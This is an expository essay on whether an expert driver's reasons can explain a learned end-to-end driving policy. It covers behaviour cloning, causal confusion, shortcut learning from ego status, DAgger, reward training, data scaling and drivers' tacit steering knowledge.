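# Can the reasons behind expert driving explain a learned driving policy?

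## What a driving policy is and what it means to explain one

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that turns camera images and other inputs into steering and speed, or into a planned path for the car to follow. Engineers conventionally build one by hand, as a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. In the end-to-end approach, a single neural network learns the whole task from examples, usually recordings of skilled driving. The trained network drives roughly as the people in the recordings did, but the recordings don't include their reasons.

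People still want to explain such a network the way they explain a driver. A driver asked why she braked at a crosswalk will probably mention someone about to step off the kerb. The same reason might explain the braking of a network that copied her, depending on what the network learned from the copying. Its braking may look the same whether or not that reason applies.

### Copying an expert

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes a fairly typical policy. Its inputs are the image from one front camera, the car's speed, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the coordinates of the destination. It outputs brake and throttle values between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1. Many other policies output waypoints, a short series of future positions, which a simple controller converts into pedal and steering commands.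 Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's network produces controls both ways and blends the results.

The expert is the driver whose behaviour the policy copies. An expert demonstration is a recording of what that driver observed and did at each moment. The expert can also be a program. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn use recordings of Roach, which learned to drive in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). When the expert is itself a learned policy, the question of whether reasons explain its driving arises for it too, so the human case is simpler to think about.

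Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to do the copying. It treats driving as supervised learning, where the observation is the question and the expert's action is the correct answer:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,\,a^{*})\sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(\pi(o),\,a^{*}\big)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of recordings, $o$ an observation from it, $a^{*}$ the expert's action on that observation, and $\pi(o)$ the action that the policy $\pi$ produces for the same observation. The loss $\ell$ grows as the two actions move apart, and training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces this approach to ALVINN, a small neural network of the late 1980s that steered a vehicle from camera images.

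The expert enters this formula only through $a^{*}$. Two policies that produce the same actions on the recordings get the same score, even if they respond to different things in the picture. The average also covers only situations that the expert got into, but the policy creates its own once it drives. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in the driving simulator CARLA, starts from the problem that small errors carry the car into states the expert never demonstrated, where the errors can compound. For example, a careful driver rarely drifts toward the kerb, so the recordings hold few examples of how to steer back from it.

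### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test replays a recording of an expert driving. At each moment the policy receives what the expert saw and proposes an action, and a program scores the proposal against what the expert did. The proposal doesn't affect the next frame, which shows the road from wherever the expert drove. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, either in a simulator or, with more risk, on a real road, so its actions affect what it sees next.

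A common open-loop score is the average displacement error, or ADE. It is the mean distance in metres between matching points on the policy's path and on the expert's:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big\lVert a_k - a_k^{*}\big\rVert_2$$

where $a_k$ is the policy's $k$-th waypoint, $a_k^{*}$ the expert's, and $T$ the number of waypoints. If three waypoints miss the expert's by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, the ADE is 0.5 metres. The score takes no account of direction, so half a metre toward a waiting pedestrian costs as much as half a metre away from her.

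Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they are a poor guide to how well a policy drives. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites a comparison of open-loop and closed-loop measures across 45 models and warns that a good open-loop score does not necessarily mean good driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, still recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary because they do not measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery from a mistake. Closed-loop tests have a different weakness: someone has to decide how the other road users behave. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds real traffic in simulation, they repeat their recorded movements, so a pedestrian steps out at the recorded second whether or not the car has slowed.

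Both kinds of test measure how the car moves. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's closed-loop scores, for instance, are the share of the route the car completes and a penalty that starts at 1.0 and falls with each infraction. Neither score drops when the car stops in the right place for the wrong reason.

### A crosswalk with a speed bump

Suppose a driver slows at a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. There is also a shallow speed bump just before the crosswalk, but she would have taken it at her normal speed. She slows because the pedestrian is about to cross. Later, a policy trained on recordings of her driving reaches the same crosswalk, again with a pedestrian waiting. It slows too and prints a one-sentence explanation.

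There are now three separate things to ask about:

- The expert's reason is the consideration in light of which the driver acted: the pedestrian about to cross.
- The cause of the policy's action is whatever input or internal state would, if it were different, change what the policy does. It could be the pedestrian. It could also be the bump, if most crosswalks in the recordings where people waited happened to have one.
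- The stated reason is the explanation in words. Here the policy produces it, though a driver or a hired annotator can produce one as well.

Any two of these can agree while the third differs. The difference shows up at the next crosswalk, which has a waiting pedestrian but no bump.

| Expert's reason | Cause of the policy's slowing | Stated reason | Next crosswalk: pedestrian, no bump |
|---|---|---|---|
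| pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | The car slows, as its explanation led people to expect |
| pedestrian | bump | pedestrian | The car does not slow, and its explanation gave no warning |
| pedestrian | bump | bump | The car does not slow, but its explanation gave warning |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | bump | The car slows, although its explanation suggested it would not |

The dangerous case is a policy that responds to the bump but prints a sentence about the pedestrian. The sentence matches the driver's reason but is false of the policy. If the policy printed a sentence about the bump instead, it would still drive badly, but the explanation would be accurate and an engineer could use it to address the fault.

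Relying on something that merely accompanied the expert's action is called causal confusion. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) lists the lack of a causal model among behavior cloning's problems. Real cases are also less clear-cut than those in the table. A network may respond partly to the pedestrian and partly to the bump, and a driver may have had both in mind.

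### Reasons and mere causes

The standard starting point for the philosophical distinction between a reason and a cause is G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Her example of an answer that falls short is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled", which gives a cause of the movement but no consideration in favour of it. Similarly, a driver who explains her braking by saying "a horn startled me" gives only a cause, while "someone was waiting to cross" gives a reason.

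In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Keshav Singh explains that Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply if the agent did not know she was doing the thing, if the movement was involuntary, or if the answer gives only evidence or a cause. The first condition makes reasons depend on how the action is described. The driver slowed intentionally, but the same press of the pedal also held up a cyclist behind her whom she had not noticed, and she had no reason for doing that. Anscombe also held that reasons are not causes. On Singh's reading, a reason makes sense of the action from the agent's own perspective, and this kind of explanation does not reduce to causal explanation. Anscombe did allow that the line between reasons and causes is not always sharp, as with "I put it down because he told me to".

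Donald Davidson replied in 1963 with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He took a reason to be a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, the driver wants to let people cross safely and believes that slowing will do it. Davidson's main argument against Anscombe's side was that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. If the driver also hated bumps, she would have two good reasons to slow, but she could still have slowed only because of the pedestrian. Davidson thought causation was the only good candidate for what that "because" means, so the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to brake.

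*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, credits him with making the causal view dominant. Deviant causal chains are a well-known difficulty for that view. Suppose the driver wants to let the pedestrian cross, and the thought of hitting her is so unnerving that the driver's foot jerks onto the brake. The right attitude and belief have caused the right movement, but the driver did not brake for that reason. So even on a causal view, a consideration has to cause an action in the right way to be the reason for it.

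We can apply this argument to a driving policy without settling it. If Davidson is right, the reason made a difference to what the driver did, and we can ask whether it makes the same difference to what the policy does. Anscombe's account implies something similar. A person who does one thing in order to bring about another cannot keep that intention after accepting that the second will not happen. If the driver learns that the woman at the kerb is only waiting for a bus, the driver can no longer be slowing in order to let her cross.

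The expert's reason can therefore explain a policy only if the policy responds to the same consideration when the situation changes. The policy should still slow for the pedestrian if the bump is removed, and if only the pedestrian is removed, it should carry on as this driver would have. Removing the pedestrian would reveal nothing if the driver also braked for bumps, since she would slow either way. Harder changes test whether the policy is responding to the same consideration as the expert. For example, a policy that brakes for any upright human outline near white stripes would pass both of these tests but also stop for a life-size figure on an advertising board. The match between a policy and an expert's reason is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how many kinds of change somebody has tried.

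Meeting the condition would show that the driver's reason can be used to predict what the policy will do next, which is most of what an engineer or an accident investigator wants from an explanation. It would not show that the policy has reasons of its own, since even a simple automatic brake responds to pedestrians.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it fits the scene and the action, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the action. Plausible explanations are easy to give, and the philosophy of reasons helps to show why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a finance minister has a good reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister might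 instead introduce the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she cited child obesity at the press conference, everything she said about the tax could be true without being the reason she introduced it.

A waiting pedestrian is a good reason to slow, even if something else made the car slow. Anyone who looks at the picture can give that reason, and so can a model trained on enough similar explanations.

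The problem has become practical with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images, write text about the scene and output a driving path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, where writing the text improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, where the text reflects the process that selects the action. A model can have the first without the second. They write such a policy as a product of two steps:

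$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

The model first writes a text explanation $z$ from the observation $o$, then chooses the action $a$ from both. Because the second step also uses $o$, the image can determine the path directly, and the explanation may have no effect on the action even though it was written first.

Their example is a fallen tree that blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line permits a change, and it changes lanes. If those statements produced the lane change, the car should go straight on when the tree is edited out of the image. This edit is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing while holding the rest fixed to see what depends on it. It is a good test of whether the tree mattered but a weaker test of whether the text mattered, because removing the tree changes both the text and the path,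 and the path might have changed even without the text. Testing whether the text mattered requires changing the text while keeping the image fixed.

### Control, manoeuvres and routes

How much a reason can explain also depends on the part of driving. Control means continuously holding a lane and a speed. Manoeuvres are actions like yielding, overtaking or turning. Route choice is a level above both. The driver at the crosswalk took this street because the bridge was closed, and she slowed because a pedestrian was waiting. She probably could not say why she pressed the brake as hard as she did, or why she eased off when she did. Much of that is tacit knowledge, which a person uses in skilled action but cannot fully put into words. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compare end-to-end learning to the reflex-like part of human driving, which takes little conscious attention.

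Route choice is the easiest level to give reasons for, but often the least relevant to a learned policy, because in designs like Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's the policy receives the navigation command as an input. Manoeuvres are the level at which reasons apply to learned behaviour, and Foutter and colleagues' model gives its explanations at this level. Its text ends in a decision from a fixed vocabulary, such as yielding, following the car ahead or keeping the lane, and the model then turns that decision into waypoints. Many different sets of waypoints count as yielding, so even a faithful statement that the car yielded to a pedestrian does not explain why it stopped two metres short of the crossing rather than four, a difference that affects the policy's ADE score.

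## How copying an expert's actions can teach the wrong causes

Suppose a recording of a drive has ten frames per second, and the driver changes what she is doing once every ten seconds, for example from holding her speed to braking. A policy that ignores the road and repeats her last action is then right on 99 of every 100 frames. But it gets every change wrong, which adds up to 360 errors in an hour of driving.

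In an open-loop test, the last action is always the driver's, so the policy matches the driver again one frame after each change. When the policy controls the car, the last action is its own, so it never brakes if it starts out moving and never pulls away if it starts out stopped. A policy that responded to the road but made scattered errors on 3% of frames would probably drive much better, yet it would score lower on the open-loop test.

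Behaviour cloning can produce a policy that does little more than repeat the expert's last action. Training favours whatever predicts her next action. If the inputs reveal her last action, through a memory of past frames or a speed reading, then repeating it is an easy way to reduce the loss. The best predictor of her braking may be something she never considered, or even an effect of the braking itself. This is the main argument that imitation needs the expert's reasons as well as her actions.

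### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, B brakes for pedestrians, but A has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light only comes on when A brakes, A drives badly.

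In ordinary supervised learning, A's mistake would do little harm. The light also accompanies braking in recordings that A has never seen, so A would pass a test on them. The mistake causes trouble when A drives, because the light then follows A's decisions instead of the expert's. Extra information can make a policy worse in this way, since each additional input may accompany the expert's action without causing it.

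De Haan and colleagues write this in the notation of causal inference. Let $X$ be the inputs and $A$ the expert's action. Behaviour cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of the action given that the inputs happen to have certain values. A policy that has to act for itself needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of the action if someone intervened to set the inputs to those values. When the dashboard light is on, the driver is almost certainly braking, but if a mechanic wired the light to stay on, she would brake no more than usual. Under mild assumptions, de Haan and colleagues prove that a policy that correctly predicts the expert's action under every such intervention must have identified the action's true causes.

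Statistics on the recordings alone may not identify those causes. In MountainCar, a small test problem in which a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the researchers added the previous action as an extra input and measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, while the irrelevant extra input carried 0.654, more than the weaker of the two real causes. Accounting for the previous state and action didn't identify the real causes either. All three values fell below 0.03 bits, because the past almost entirely determines the current state and so even the real causes seemed to add almost no information.

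### Choosing among possible causes

Their remedy is to train one network that can drive under every hypothesis about what matters, and then to experiment. A hypothesis $G$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each input variable, where a one means "this is a cause of the expert's action". The policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([\,X \odot G,\ G\,]\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the inputs by the list entry by entry, which blanks out every variable marked zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives the list itself, so it knows what is missing. During training, the program draws lists at random, and the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from whatever remains. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible lists, or more than a billion for 30 variables.

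The learner can then choose between hypotheses in two ways. In expert-query mode, it finds the situations where versions of the policy disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. In policy-execution mode, it tries versions of the policy in the environment without an expert and records the total reward of each run. Either way, it can't try a billion lists, so it fits one weight per variable by linear regression and shifts its sampling toward the lists that look promising.

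For video games, a separate network first compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, because an image isn't already divided into variables. Ideally each number describes one thing, such as the position of the ball. When the researchers mixed the variables together in MountainCar, the method's reward fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

They tested the method on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on three Atari games. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. For the "confounded" version of each game, the researchers printed the expert's previous action on the screen as a small number. The final paper plots the resulting rewards as curves, but the May 2019 preprint by de Haan and colleagues gives numbers:

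| What the policy had to work with | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Screen with previous action | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Original screen, compressed | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Screen with previous action, compressed | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| The same, with causes chosen by trial | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

Adding one small number to the screen turned a winning Pong player into a losing one, even though the losing player had the lower error on held-out recordings. Choosing the causes by trial recovered most of the loss in Pong and about half of it in Enduro, and in UpNDown it did better than the compressed original. Querying the expert worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. The researchers' explanation is that agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy performs.

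The method sorts the variables into causes and non-causes, which provides something like an explanation. To check the sorting in Pong, the researchers randomized the variables marked as non-causes and looked at the resulting images. The printed number changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

This work is still some way from driving, because the researchers planted the misleading input themselves in every task and left realistic settings to future work. Choosing causes by trial would also be hard to justify on a public road, since it means running some policies that ignore pedestrians. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither expert queries nor rewards. It starts the expert from randomly chosen states and masks any observation that shows no statistical sign of linking the starting state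 to the expert's next action. The paper proves that under certain assumptions this never masks a real cause, but its experiments are also on small control problems.

De Haan and colleagues reprint an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared two policies that were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. The policy with this history predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. The policy without it drove nearly twice as far, with 1.30 interventions against 2.94 and 3.38 collisions against 6.49. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the policy without the history did better on every driving measure.

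### Copied motion in driving systems

Driving researchers had seen this symptom long before it had this name. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 2006 work on a small off-road vehicle, where past steering predicted present steering. Later systems had the same problem with braking, so once the car began to brake, it kept braking.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, uses stop signs to illustrate the problem. The team trained a policy on about 60 days of continuous human driving. Its input is a drawing of the scene from above, which includes a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the last eight seconds. When a human driver slows for a stop sign, the dots bunch up, so a network can learn to stop when the dots bunch up, regardless of the sign. This works on the recordings, but when the network drives,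 the dots come from its own motion. It hasn't started slowing, so the dots don't bunch up, and it drives through the stop sign.

As a crude fix, the researchers erased the car's past positions from half of the training examples and left only its current one, so the network had to predict the coming stop from something else in the scene. They also added synthetic mistakes by shifting the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road, which the recorded driver never did, and extra loss terms penalized the network for collisions and for leaving the road.

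The synthetic mistakes made a large difference. In 20 simulated tests that started the car out of position near a curve, the version with only erased trails never recovered. The version that added altered paths recovered in half of the tests, and the final version recovered in all of them. In tests with a parked car to get around, the final version hit it in 10% of runs, and the others hit it in about half. The effect of the erased trails is harder to judge because every version in the comparison had them. On the Atari games, a similar random erasing of inputs did worse than choosing the causes, and in Pong it scored −8.3, below even the uncorrected player.

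Bansal and colleagues also ran the kind of test needed in the crosswalk example. They simulated 20 scenarios with the stop sign drawn in and then without it, and did the same for other vehicles. The car behaved correctly every time, so the sign was evidently a cause of its stopping. The test covers only two causes, in simulation, but it is much better evidence than a low prediction error. The simplest version of the model had a lower open-loop error than the final version but drove far worse.

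### Cars that stay stopped

A policy can also learn the wrong cause from the car's own speed. A driver stopped at a red light stays still for many frames and pulls away in only a few. Codevilla and his co-authors found that policies trained in the CARLA simulator learned to associate low speed with no throttle. Some of their cars stopped and never started again, which they call the inertia problem. If such a car stayed at a green light and printed "waiting for the light", the explanation would fit a driver in the recordings, but the car would be staying still because its speed was zero.

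More data could make this worse. In an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%. With 100 hours, it completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. A separate count of cars that stopped using the throttle also rose with the amount of data. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add more of the same much faster than they add variety.

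More training data did not hurt performance in every condition. In the town where the researchers had collected the data, both policies completed about 97% of trips. On unfamiliar streets in familiar weather, the policy trained on more data did better, completing 72% of trips against 66%. It did worse when the streets and weather were both new. These results come from one simulator and one fairly small network, and the researchers found that training on the same recordings with a different random seed could produce a car that crashed more or one that stopped more.

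A policy needs to know its speed to tell whether to accelerate or brake, so removing the speed input isn't a good solution. Instead, the researchers trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to notice visual cues such as free space ahead and traffic lights. On empty, unfamiliar roads in new weather, this raised the completion rate from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

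### Good scores without looking at the road

A few years later, the same shortcut turned out to account for much of the apparent progress on nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings. An earlier study had shown that a small network with no camera input could match the best systems on nuScenes by using the car's past path and its "ego status", such as its speed and acceleration. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated this without the past path, because a human driver had produced it, and the network did almost as well.

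The comparison includes two well-known camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, each with and without ego status. Path error is the average displacement error (ADE) over points one, two and three seconds ahead. The last column gives the share of predicted paths that run into the edge of the road.

| Policy | Path error (m) | Hits road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at current speed | 0.83 | 8.62 |
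| Ego status and route command, no camera | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras without ego status | 1.03 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, cameras with ego status | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras without ego status | 1.25 | 3.82 |
| VAD, cameras with ego status | 0.37 | 2.47 |

The network without camera input has a lower path error than UniAD, which uses cameras. Driving straight ahead also has a lower path error than both camera systems when they lack ego status. This is partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the next three seconds look much like the last. UniAD without ego status has nearly three times the path error of the network without camera input, but the road-edge column shows that it leaves the road less often.

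Li and colleagues then replaced every camera image given to VAD with a blank one. Its perception of other road users failed completely, but its planned paths barely changed. When they set the speed input to 100 metres per second, the planned paths became absurd. So on these recordings, speed was the main cause of VAD's planned paths, and the camera images had little effect.

Speed is harder to deal with than the dashboard light because it does help determine where the car can be a second later, and a careful driver takes it into account. The policy goes wrong when it relies on speed where the driver relied on the road, and removing speed from the input would also remove its legitimate use. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a network with one branch that plans from the surroundings without ego status and another that uses it, and reports less reliance on the shortcut.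 *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving, and adds that language input may introduce shortcuts of its own.

### The reply from feedback

The strongest challenge to this diagnosis comes from Spencer and colleagues, who argue that apparent causal confusion comes mostly from feedback, in which the policy's output changes its later input. Suppose a car approaches a yellow light and brakes once by mistake. The braking becomes part of the policy's next input, which leads it to predict more braking, and the car ends up in situations that the expert never recorded.

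A confounder, in the strict sense, is a hidden common cause that makes two things appear related. Spencer's team also objects that they could find none in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, where the previous state and action are fully visible. Because nothing is hidden, behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy without any causal analysis if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They therefore attribute the failures to too little data, or to a network that can't represent the expert exactly.

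If feedback is the problem, the obvious solution is to give the learner practice with its own mistakes. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, does this. The learner drives, the expert says what she would have done in each situation the learner got into, and the learner trains on those answers as well. The gain is easiest to see in the worst-case guarantees. If a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of frames, then over $T$ steps its expected number of wrong actions is at most

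$$T^2\varepsilon \ \text{ for behaviour cloning}, \qquad T\varepsilon \ \text{ for DAgger.}$$

For a minute of driving at ten frames per second, $T$ is 600. With one disagreement in 10,000 frames, the bounds are 36 wrong actions for plain copying and 0.06 for DAgger. The copying bound grows with $T^2$ because a mistake can happen at any step, and in the worst case every action after it is wrong too. With DAgger, the learner has already practised what to do after a mistake, so a mistake affects only about one step. The DAgger bound is simplified here to count all wrong actions equally.

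The original experiments give some support to this reply. De Haan and colleagues also tried GAIL, which lets the learner act and trains it until its behaviour resembles the expert's. GAIL does not analyse causes, yet adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to how it learned. On Hopper, it needed about 1,500 practice episodes, while choosing among causes took tens. On the Atari games, it never got above chance. DAgger also needed tens of thousands of expert answers on Hopper. Practice can therefore replace causal analysis, at least in simple tasks, but the learner may need a lot of it.

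I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In DAgger, nobody tells the learner why the expert acts, but her answers can still show what she responds to if she is asked about the right situations. Suppose the learner has braked by mistake on an empty road, so that the dashboard light is on, and the expert's answer is "accelerate". Her answer shows that the light doesn't make her brake, which is the same kind of causal information that the expert-query method collects.

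Asking the expert what to do is often impractical. She would have to supply precise steering and pedal commands for a car she isn't controlling, and a half-trained policy could put her in dangerous situations. Spencer and colleagues therefore separate problems by difficulty. In easy problems, the network can represent the expert exactly, and plain behaviour cloning with enough data is sufficient. They found that the common research benchmarks are easy in this sense. In intermediate problems, the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, and a good simulator can replace asking her, because it reveals where the learner's own driving leads and lets training give more weight to the relevant recordings. In the hardest problems, the network can't match the expert and the learner reaches situations she never visited, so training requires asking her.

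The stuck car seems to belong in the middle group, because expert drivers also sit at lights that have just turned green, but only for a moment. If such frames make up 1 in 1,000 of the recordings and half of a stuck policy's driving, the learner is in that situation 500 times as often as the expert. For this group, behaviour cloning's guarantee weakens in proportion to that ratio, so over a minute of driving it would be barely better than the worst case.

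Feedback also doesn't explain every case of learning the wrong cause. The speed bump in front of the crosswalk is there whatever the car does, and a policy that slows for bumps would fail at a crosswalk without one even if it had never made a mistake before. DAgger would correct it only if the learner's route included such a crosswalk and the expert was available to give the right action. The guarantee for unlimited data also depends on seeing such cases, because it assumes the recordings cover every situation, including pedestrians at crosswalks without bumps.

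Hidden causes are a further exception, and Spencer and colleagues accept that these would cause failures even with unlimited data. Researchers disagree about whether the brake light example involves one. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the hidden common cause, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. That is reasonable if the learner can't see the hazard, but in the original example the pedestrian is visible. A clearer example of a hidden cause is a horn that the driver hears but a camera doesn't record.

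### Adding rewards

A policy may not need the expert's reasons if it can learn from the consequences of its actions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), by Lu and colleagues at Waymo, takes this approach by adding reinforcement learning to imitation for challenging driving scenarios. A more recent method, RAD, trains the policy by trial and error inside reconstructed 3D scenes. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), RAD's rewards are meant to help the policy learn real causal relationships.

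Training with rewards would help correct errors that imitation misses. A car that waits forever at a green light matches the recordings on most frames, but it gets no reward for progress. A car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on will eventually hit something and be penalized, however well it imitated the expert. The Atari results support this, since choosing causes by reward worked there and asking the expert didn't. The extra loss terms in ChauffeurNet apply a milder version of this idea by penalizing collisions without any trial and error.

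But a reward only distinguishes between causes that lead to different outcomes during training. If every simulated crosswalk with a waiting pedestrian also has a bump, slowing for the bump earns as much reward as slowing for the pedestrian. Someone has to think of removing the bump, and they probably will only if they already suspect it matters.

Training a policy with rewards as well as recordings can also make the expert's reasons a weaker explanation of its braking, because her example is then only one of the things that shaped it. A policy rewarded for avoiding collisions may brake earlier than any driver in the recordings, or in response to something the expert ignored. That could make it a safer driver, so someone who only wants fewer crashes would have no reason to object.

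### More driving data

The simplest response to this problem is to collect more data. Copying the last action is right on 99% of frames regardless of how much driving is recorded, but the number of exceptions grows with the recording. At 360 changes of action an hour, 16 hours of driving contain 5,760 exceptions, and 8,192 hours contain almost three million. Once a large network has learned to copy the last action, it can reduce its loss further only by predicting these exceptions correctly, which requires using information about the road.

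Those two amounts are the ends of the range in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which trained a camera-based policy on increasing amounts of data and tested it in both open and closed loop. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the gains as roughly log-linear in both kinds of test, meaning that each doubling of the data improves results by about the same amount. The range covers nine doublings, so the last, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, helps about as much as the first, from 16 to 32. Two other large studies found power laws, where each doubling removes a similar fraction of the error.

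These results are evidence against the idea that imitation stops improving. They also suggest that the 2019 finding of worse driving with more data isn't a general rule, since it came from 100 hours in one simulated town. But an overall score can rise steadily while a particular fault remains, especially if the fault appears in rare situations.

The evidence on particular faults is thinner and mostly older. In the experiments by Codevilla and his co-authors, going from 10 to 100 hours of training data reduced red-light violations from 47% of lights to 27% in the training town. In a new town with new weather, violations rose from 64% to 78%, and more cars got stuck. ChauffeurNet's developers found that without their additions, 30 million examples were not enough to stop the car from colliding with a parked vehicle or getting stuck behind it. The reliance on ego status in nuScenes also seems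 unlikely to disappear with more of the same recordings, as long as three quarters of them show a car going straight.

The kind of data probably matters more than the number of hours. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 scaling study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. The causal argument would lead us to expect this, because things that usually occur together often occur separately in rare scenarios. A few recordings of pedestrians at crosswalks without speed bumps would do more to correct the policy than another thousand hours in a town with a bump before every crosswalk. Finding out which faults shrink with scale would require repeating tests like the blank camera and the missing stop sign on the same policy trained on 16 hours, 8,192 hours, and several amounts in between.

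## What drivers do but cannot describe

Even people who steer well every day often give the wrong answer when asked what they were responding to as they steered.

Roman Mars, the host of the radio programme 99% Invisible, described an easy demonstration in an episode about the research of Steve Cloete, a human factors engineer. Someone grips an imaginary steering wheel and mimes moving into the lane on the right. Most people turn the wheel right and then back to the centre, leaving out the leftward turn they routinely make when driving. In a real car, the mimed movement would take them round a corner. To change lanes, a driver has to turn the wheel right, bring it back through the centre, turn it about as far to the left, and then centre it again.

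### Changing lanes in the dark

Miming is an unusual task, so the mistake could come from the miming rather than from what drivers know. Guy Wallis and colleagues tested people who were actually steering, in a simulator. *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control* (Xu, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Wallis supervised, recounts and extends these experiments.

In the 2002 study, drivers changed lanes normally when they could see the road. When the screen went dark, they turned toward the new lane but did not steer back the other way to straighten the car, so it continued at an angle and left the road on that side. They could learn to change lanes in the dark, but only if they found out after each attempt where the car had gone.

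In 2007, Wallis and a partly different team repeated the task in a simulator on a platform that tilted and rolled with the car, and drivers made the same error. A glimpse of the road lasting a tenth of a second restored a nearly normal lane change if it came around the end of the first movement. The drivers could evidently make the return movement, but something they saw had to prompt it.

### Why the wheel has to turn back

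For a car at constant speed on a straight road, the manoeuvre has four steps:

1. The driver turns the wheel right. The car's heading swings to the right, and it starts to move toward the next lane.
2. She centres the wheel. The heading stops changing, but it still points to the right, so the car keeps moving sideways.
3. She turns the wheel left until the heading lines up with the road again.
4. She centres the wheel, and the car goes straight along the new lane.

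In symbols, let $\delta$ be the wheel angle, $\psi$ the heading relative to the road, $y$ the sideways position and $v$ the speed. A dot means a rate of change, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the car and its speed. For small angles,

$$\dot\psi = c\,\delta, \qquad \dot y \approx v\,\psi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot y \approx v\,c\,\delta .$$

The wheel therefore controls the car's sideways acceleration. Centring it stops the sideways speed from growing but does not remove the speed the car already has. A driver at 60 km/h who stops steering after step 2, with the car pointing 5 degrees away from the road's direction, moves sideways at about 1.5 metres per second and crosses a 3.5-metre lane in less than 2.5 seconds.

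Cloete and Wallis proposed in 2009 that drivers treat the wheel as a rate control, as if its angle set the car's sideways speed and the car could slide across the road without changing its heading. In such a car, turning the wheel right and then centring it would complete a lane change. They tested the idea by having drivers go around an obstacle and return to their own lane. A real car needs three steering movements for this (right, left, right), while a sliding car needs only two (right, left). Without vision, drivers made two and ended up in the neighbouring lane. They did turn the wheel past the centre, which rules out the explanation that drivers without vision are just reluctant to do so.

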